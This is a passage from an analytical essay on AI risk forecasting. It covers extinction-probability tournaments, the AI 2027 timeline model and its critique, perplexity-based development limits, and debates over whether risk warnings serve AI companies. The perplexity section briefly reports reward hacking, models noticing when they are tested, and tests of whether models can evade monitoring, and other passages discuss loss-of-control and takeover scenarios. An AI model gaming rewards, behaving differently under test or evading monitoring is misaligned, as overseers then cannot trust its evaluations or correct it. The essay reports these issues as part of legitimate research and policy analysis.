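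Scoring long-range questions early tends to make forecasters look too cautious, because something forecast to happen by 2040 can happen in 2026 but can't be ruled out until 2040. Questions about a fixed date, such as what a benchmark score will be at the end of a year, are a fairer test, and forecasters have erred in both directions on them.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely changed either figure. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on extinction, so that accuracy doesn't show which group to trust more. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI benchmarks are some reason to doubt their low estimate, but someone can underestimate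 how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

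Some forecasts of catastrophe have closer dates, but when a rare event doesn't happen, that does little to show which forecast was better. At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5 per cent chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some AI systems by the end of the year. If the year ends without such a loss, that will be very weak evidence for favouring a sceptic's forecast of 0.01 per cent over hers.

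She also gave a 10 per cent chance that AI could almost fully replace the technical staff at the leading AI company by then. People can check this forecast of AI's ability, at least if the company lets them see enough of its work. Checking such steps helps, but forecasters still have to judge how likely those steps are to lead to catastrophe.

### What the 2026 review recommends

Sarma and colleagues used AI models to draft most of their April 2026 review, then checked the text themselves. They found that surveys, forecasting websites and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They are much more confident in that shift, and in data on computing power and investment, than in any particular year for AGI's arrival.

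The methods are only partly independent, which weakens the review's case for treating agreement between them as a stronger signal. Survey respondents and users of forecasting websites read the same announcements and look at the same METR chart. The review itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and may make the same errors. Agreement among forecasters is still evidence that informed people changed their minds, but it is weaker evidence that they were right to do so.

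The review's main advice to officials is to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools, not point estimates to optimize around". Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. They also want officials to decide in advance what evidence should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

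They also want forecasters to say how the probabilities would change under different policies, since knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given action would make it less likely. Research funders and governments should pay for independent checks of influential models, more varied methods and continuous testing of AI systems. Companies should measure how far AI is automating their own research. These measurements are especially important for the proposed triggers, because outsiders can't reliably tell when AI has automated half of a company's research.

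This approach suits decisions that make sense over a wide range of dates, such as hiring government experts who can test AI models. Planners who use it still need probabilities. A finance ministry that can prepare properly for only three scenarios has to choose them from dozens, and it will probably leave out the ones it thinks least likely. Sarma and colleagues ask planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, but "plausible" is a rough judgement of probability, as it was for the climate modellers.

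### Where forecasts enter governance

Expected dates for AGI already influence policy advice. In RAND exercises that Sarma and colleagues describe, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely less on predicted dates. They base extra safeguards on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than on when AGI is expected to arrive. Staff test models for these abilities, but they still need short-range forecasts because a model may improve between rounds of tests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for example, called for informal forecasts of whether further training would raise a model's test results before the next full assessment.

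The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires makers of the most advanced models to define tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys and other people's forecasts, but they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

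The same companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, but a rating such as "moderate" can be enough. Under the code, companies therefore give a date for abilities, where forecasters have at least a short record, but can give a verbal rating for harm, where forecasters have almost none. A company that gets the date wrong must still apply the safeguards for whatever tier its model reaches, though it may not have them ready in time.

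## Whether the charge of hubris holds against AI risk forecasts

The European code lets a company call a harm "moderate" instead of giving it a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should ignore probabilities of human extinction from AI altogether. They object to officials using such forecasts to justify costly restrictions, but not to the forecasts as research or to companies using them. A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, they argue, and it can't give one if the forecaster can't explain the number.

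### Three ways to reach a probability

An insurer estimates a driver's risk by induction from the records of similar drivers. Using a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. Even unusual political events can be compared with past ones. Tetlock noted that people wondering in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI extinction differs from the insurance and political cases only in degree, so their argument better supports giving a very wide range of probabilities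 than giving none.

Astronomers can also use deduction to estimate the risk from asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Cotra's comparison of computers with the human brain, for example, is about when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

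The remaining basis for these forecasts is subjective judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while the middle half of the superforecasters put it between almost zero and 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet, because computers run better in the cold.

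Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be long enough to make up for a forecaster's inability to explain a number. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. By their calculation, showing that the other is better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

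Those totals depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough to tell them apart. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities between 0 and 1 per cent, about 1,400 questions would be enough to distinguish them under the logarithmic score. A habit of exaggerating rare risks is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,400 resolved questions about disasters that resemble losing control of AI.

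Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. They mention possible underestimation only in a note, and set it aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Both groups in the tournament, however, had underestimated AI's abilities.

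Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in April 2025 in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The argument is convincing as a case against treating 3 per cent, or any other single figure, as a measurement, but it does not establish that the forecasters themselves showed hubris. The tournament's organisers published the whole spread of answers and the reasons behind them, and Narayanan and Kapoor praise the organisers for doing so. An official who quotes the median without the spread is claiming more than the forecasters did.

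### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers may disagree about what "negligible" means. Hickman also thinks changes in a forecast can be more useful than its level. By mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine. Their forecast rose to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Some newspapers were still saying then that Russia wouldn't invade, but it did on 24 February.

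The Ukraine forecast is a good defence of assigning probabilities to unusual events, but a weak defence of assigning them to extinction, because Russia had already seized Crimea, satellites could see its troops, and everyone knew the outcome within months.

One of Hickman's other examples helps her case by accident. A sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, and gives a 1 per cent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures contradict one another, because the cases that include an attack already contribute:

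0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times the sceptic's total. Readers can find the mistake only because Hickman put the sceptic's views in numbers instead of words like "negligible" and "more worried".

Another objection is to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that governments reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader commented beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say that restrictions would raise it. People can know that something raises a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Doctors knew this about smoking, but they had studied thousands of smokers. There is no such record of countries that restricted advanced AI, so the argument that risk estimates are unreliable weakens confidence in leaving AI alone as well as in restricting it.

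### When the disagreement matters

How much the spread of estimates matters depends on the price of the measure. As with the $2 million river wall, the threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the damage it would prevent. Let the damage be 100 units and let the estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent:

- If the measure costs 1 unit, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100 = 1 per cent. Some estimates are above it and some below, so they do not settle the question.
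- If it costs 0.05 units, the threshold is 0.05 per cent. Every estimate is higher, so all the forecasters should support it.
- If it costs 20 units, the threshold is 20 per cent, and none of them should.

The estimates are therefore useless for some decisions and adequate for others. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view when they ask for policies that suit a range of estimates, but a government can't follow their advice without knowing the range.

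Officials cannot settle the case of the 1-unit measure by averaging 0.1 and 10 per cent, because the result depends on which average they use. The ordinary average is 5.05 per cent, which favours the measure. The geometric average, which forecasters often prefer for numbers of very different sizes, is exactly 1 per cent, which leaves the choice evenly balanced. A statistician who picks one of these averages has therefore made the decision, and this is the kind of hidden judgement Jasanoff criticises.

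Real measures seldom remove the whole risk of a catastrophe. If the one costing 0.05 units reduces the risk by only a tenth, its threshold rises to 0.5 per cent and the forecasters disagree again. Another reader of the essay pointed out that AI lacks a clear baseline for measuring such a reduction, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway to sell them.

### The model behind AI 2027

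*AI 2027* did more than most forecasts to explain its numbers, publishing the code and parameters of its model for when AI would outperform human programmers. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model and found serious faults.

One version of the model extended the trend in METR's 80 per cent time horizon, starting from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 per cent to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

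4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When another reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's most likely date for superhuman programming was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal also showed that a different curve fitted the past data about equally well and gave a time horizon of only a few months in 2030.

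The forecasters preferred another version, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on a set of research tasks. They described fitting a curve to past scores, but then entered dates based on their own judgement. The curve gave an 80 per cent range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Titotal at first accused them of leaving the use of judgement out of their explanation, but withdrew the accusation after finding the dates in a table.

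Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that a graph they had circulated did not represent a typical run of the model. They also dropped an argument that companies were releasing models sooner after training, because titotal had shown that it pointed towards slower progress. Lifland had already produced an updated model, with medians of 2029 and 2030.

They did not concede the main point, because they thought leaving out an important factor for lack of data would be worse than guessing. They also defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can do 100-year tasks may need few new skills to do 1,000-year tasks, whereas going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require many. They said that even without that curve, their model gave a more than 10 per cent chance of superhuman programmers arriving by the end of 2027.

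Other readers were similarly divided. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique and reported that its author had also found the curve suspicious and had given it a probability of about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

Titotal made the stronger argument about the curve, because the reasons for it were weak and it strongly affected the dates. But a weak model can still give the right date. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in 2026 was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. If superhuman programmers arrive in 2027, the forecasters will deserve credit for the date but not for the curve, which would have given nearly the same answer from a starting point of 15 billionths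 of a second.

Publishing the code answers part of Jasanoff's complaint about hidden judgement, because an outsider was able to find the 10 per cent figure, test it and get a reply. But only someone who could read the code could do this, and most people saw only the story or the graph. The published ranges were also too narrow, because the original simulation varied many inputs but left out uncertainty about the 10 per cent figure, one of the numbers that mattered most. Lifland later changed the simulation to vary that figure too.

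Lifland also acknowledged that the forecast carried no prominent warning that it depended on judgement as well as on trends. He hesitated to add one because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. Leaving out a warning for that reason makes a forecast look more certain than the forecaster thinks it is, even if anyone can download the code. The *AI 2027* website did, however, describe predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task. The charge of hubris therefore applies more to the circulated graph than to the forecasters' own beliefs.

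### Which AI risks belong to the known world

Nordmann would ask whether a forecast extends the world we know or presupposes a transformed one. A forecast of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid extends the known world, since engineers know how grids fail, criminals already attack them, and officials can prepare without imagining a new society. The same is true of forecasts of fraud and many kinds of job loss. A forecast that superintelligent machines will run the economy presupposes a transformed world, and nobody can say much about what its inhabitants would want.

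Extinction forecasts combine both kinds of claim. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who thought the danger was small, multiplied five probabilities: that someone builds AGI this century, that powerful AI agents arrive before it is easy to give them the right goals, that some get the wrong goals, that those agents could take over, and that no well-behaved AI stops them.

0.95 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.9 per cent

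Forecasters can base the estimate for AGI partly on trends, and researchers can study wrong goals in today's models. But the chances of a takeover, and of another AI preventing it, depend on a contest between machines that don't exist yet. If each of these two probabilities could be anything from 5 to 95 per cent, and the other three stay the same, the result ranges from 0.03 to 11 per cent. Guesses about a transformed world can therefore produce almost the whole spread of estimates in the tournament.

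This supports Nordmann's doubts about the final number, but it does not justify ignoring the danger. Engineers who make an AI system less likely to have the wrong goals reduce the product, even if they do not know how a contest between machines would end. They do have to assume that what they learn from present systems will apply to more capable ones.

### Limiting AI by how well it predicts text

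In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a way to slow AI down without knowing what it would be able to do next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it did not train on:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

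A lower score is better. OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." Companies would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

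Pachocki is modest about the future in a way that Nordmann might accept. He extends a measured trend but does not say what it will bring, which is a real unknown. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

Pachocki also lists several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.40, the same step removes only 22 per cent. A limit of 0.68 could therefore require either a small improvement or a large one.

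Perplexity's most important weakness as a limit is that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing its own scores. He called perplexity an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

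| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz likewise noticed that OpenAI's score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models improved greatly.

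Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure once it became a target. A limit on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can train a model to maximise a score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's own tests, its larger recent models behaved slightly better than its smaller ones, so better pretraining doesn't necessarily make behaviour worse. Kaplan cautioned that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes those results harder to interpret.

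According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of a model's abilities after all its training, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. Together, these would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but not all of them are easy to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues found with abilities relevant to AI research.

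A limit on perplexity need not involve a forecast of catastrophe, just as a speed limit does not require anyone to predict a particular crash. But officials who set speed limits have records of crashes at different speeds, and no comparable records link perplexity to loss of control. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no date for the first limit, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company did not say who would check compliance or what would follow a breach.

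Pachocki publishes the weaknesses alongside the scores, so he does not make the future look more measurable than it is. OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November, when, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they called perplexity the company's closest approximation to a model's IQ. The chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for limits on how smart AI can become "relative to people". Perplexity can't provide that comparison. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, so by this measure AI passed people years ago, when it could barely write a coherent page.

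## Whether AI risk forecasts protect existing interests

Critics say that forecasts of very powerful AI help the companies that build it, even when the forecasts are frightening. OpenAI, for example, sells AI, warns that people could lose control of it, and proposes the scale on which to limit it. The status quo these critics have in mind is the leading AI companies' market power and a policy of mostly letting those companies decide what to build. They say these forecasts make AI look inevitable, narrow what governments consider, weaken democratic control, rest on unstated assumptions, and draw attention away from harms that are already happening.

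### Inevitability

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, argued that talk of AGI makes the industry's present course look unavoidable. People assume that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do little about the AI already in use. The promise of AGI also helps companies raise money and dismiss the harm AI does now. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are bad at coordinating to solve climate change and that AGI has a better chance.

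The institute makes the same charge against people who warn of extinction. It says they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage a race with China, and attract users and investors to the technology they fear.

Each company may be right that someone else will build AGI if it stops, but that does not mean someone will if they all stop. Suppose five companies are trying, and there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds within ten years. If one gave up, it would lose its business, and the chance might fall only to 90 per cent. If all five stopped under an agreement that governments enforced, the chance might fall to 20 per cent. A minister who hears only "92 per cent" may think the technology alone determines the figure and never ask about an agreement. Forecasters can prevent this by stating what they assume about policy, as the AI Futures Project does.

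The institute offers examples rather than a systematic study, and it doesn't show that investors or governments would have behaved differently without forecasts of AGI. Part of its case is out of date. It called the models of the time shallow and cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so salesmanship no longer explains why people expect powerful AI. Its point about inevitability still holds, because governments could restrict a technology that works.

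### Fewer options and less time

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The investor Marc Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast as they can. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm AI does to marginalised people now. The comparison covers what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays in it, and how much people can change it.

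Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three camps. MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects abundance if markets are left alone, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. Each camp treats its remedy as the only way to avoid an otherwise fixed outcome, which leaves little room for rules that officials adjust as they learn. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar thinking in law. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as if more computing always meant more danger.

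Three texts are too few to establish what three movements believe, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. "Determinism" is also too strong a word for some of what they found. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it thinks people can save it, and MIRI and DAIR both make conditional claims like this. The international halt that MIRI proposes may be too narrow a remedy, but it would hardly protect AI companies.

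Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) make the charge about democracy in *Creating certainty where there is none*. They closely read 31 English-language texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by "catastrophists" and five by critics of both groups, while three presented several views.

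Many of the writers said that AI would save or endanger "humanity", which hides how much more some workers and communities stand to lose than others. They also described AI as an agent with a will of its own, which makes it harder to blame the people who built or bought a system. Most importantly for forecasting, both enthusiasts and catastrophists described a single future that was arriving fast. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for democratic choice, because elections and public hearings are slow and an emergency gives power to whoever seems best able to respond, often the AI companies themselves.

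A government that expects superintelligence in eighteen months may see no point in a law that would take three years to pass. Ministers might instead ask the largest companies to draft a voluntary code. If the same government expected superintelligence in fifteen years, it could hold an inquiry and let parliament write the rules. The forecast date would have influenced who governs AI without any debate on that question.

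This mechanism is plausible, but reading texts can't show how often it operates. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also argued that calls for urgent action lacked a solid technical basis, citing evidence such as GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic, and that argument looks much weaker now. But faster progress makes their worry about democracy more pressing, because there may really be less time. The effect of urgency also depends on what people urgently want. The signatories of one of the texts, the open letter of March 2023, wanted to gain time by having AI companies stop training their most powerful models for six months.

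### What 81 papers left out

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't focus on the subject left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

Many of the papers compared AI with people as if the two were competing, and a considerable share relied on speculative ideas such as machine consciousness. Calculations of dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues think these numbers make the writers look like experts who can compute the future. The numbers need not be alarming, as one of their examples speculated that AI agents built on language models could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent.

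Almost none of the papers discussed who owns the data centres, where the chips come from or what governments might do. This omission is the most relevant to the status quo, because if AI seems to grow by itself, readers have no reason to ask who is paying for it and who could refuse.

But this may be less true of forecasting than of academic philosophy and computer science. Much influential forecasting appears on websites and in reports that the search excluded. Cotra based her 2020 forecast on the growth of computing power, and *AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China. Bareis and colleagues also rarely say how many of the 81 papers showed each fault.

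They go too far in concluding that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones, because a paper can ignore the supply of chips and still be right about what would happen if the chips were available. Their account of American politics is also doubtful. They say that Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of policymaking, but Andreessen considers claims of existential risk incorrect and campaigns against rules based on them.

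### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. According to *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the question of extinction had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by the time Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument for distraction roughly as follows:

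1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It also lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it does distract them.

Swoboda and colleagues found both premises largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, and they usually played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs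 exist. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to stop a future system from escaping control.

One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter, and much of their evidence consists of single examples. Newsom's decisions show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but they don't show what he would have signed without that talk. The vetoed bill is better evidence about whose interests the warnings serve. It would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Newsom said it could burden the state's AI companies. If warnings of catastrophe mainly helped these companies, they would have had less reason to fight a law based on those warnings.

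Whether work on present harms suffers also depends on whether the money and attention given to extinction risk are new or diverted from that work. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI research, all of it on bias. If it becomes worried about extinction and moves $2 million, research on bias loses $2 million. If a new donor gives $5 million for research on extinction instead, research on bias loses nothing, though its share of the total falls from 100 to 67 per cent. A critic who looks at shares of money or headlines will see distraction in both cases.

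The best direct test is a set of three online experiments in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi then asked how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter.

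The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Question about immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
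|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| How likely are they? (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the idea of distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with a 5 per cent threshold, three or four would be expected to look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. The larger third study didn't replicate the fall. Its result was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.18 to +0.40. That range includes a small fall but excludes one of 0.42.

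Participants in all groups of the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. However, the participants saw the headlines only once before answering, and none was setting the next year's priorities for a government or funder. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not against its effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

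Warnings of extinction could also protect AI companies by failing to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that such warnings have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture how the danger would affect them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, campaigners who want strict rules may have chosen a weak argument, but that would be a mistake about persuasion rather than a service to industry.

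### Desirable policies that experts do not expect

A forecast can also weaken a policy by making it look unrealistic. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report figures that could have this effect in *Governing rapid technological change*. In mid-2024 they ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that maps disagreement about what to do. The RAND forecasters of 1964 had used the Delphi method to seek agreement about what would happen. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 specialists in European AI policy, and 29 took part, mostly academics, officials and people from think tanks. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both.

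In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely). These are the average ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong global institutions or treaties govern AI by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies | 4.14 | 2.82 |
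| Public infrastructure and open-source systems are central to the EU's success | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays suitable as AI improves | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Governments severely restrict ever larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 |

Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability. The experts did rate the two most desirable outcomes as less probable than the next three. But they both wanted and expected severe restrictions least, so they didn't simply consider good policies unlikely. A score of 2.82 from about 22 people, close to the neutral point of 3, is also poor evidence that citizen panels are unrealistic.

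An official might still read it that way and, with money for only one project, choose the AI Office (3.23) over citizen panels (2.82). That reasoning would be partly circular, like that of the councillors who dropped the car-free city centre. Five of the first-round experts worked for the European Commission or Parliament, which would have to create the panels, so they were partly predicting what their own colleagues would do. A campaigner could instead use the same table to find where support exists but pressure is missing.

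The survey's one hint of discouragement is that the experts ranked citizen participation last among five priorities for AI governance, which the researchers suspect was partly due to doubts about feasibility. But the difference was slight, with average ranks running only from 2.81 to 3.14. The second round can't settle the matter either, because the researchers gave the panel only general findings from the first. A better test would be to show half of a group of officials both columns and the other half only the desirability scores, then ask each half what it would fund.

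Ojanen and colleagues think talk of a race to AGI widens the gap, because governments fear that the policies people want would make Europe lose. This is an interpretation, and the survey also didn't ask how likely citizen panels would be if the Commission proposed them. A low estimate would have pointed to a real obstacle, such as opposition from member states, rather than the Commission's own reluctance.

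### Warnings used against the companies

Two events in November 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasts of AI risk only help the industry. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. The groups cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity to support their case.

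The groups may lose, perhaps because a court decides that the danger is too speculative. But if any executives issued such warnings as advertising, they have given their opponents evidence. The lawsuit also shows that people outside the industry can use the companies' forecasts to demand something the companies don't want.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a more modest step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so Anthropic was acting on an expectation of future danger. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each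 new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project then estimated, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals are free to carry on, which probably explains part of the difference.

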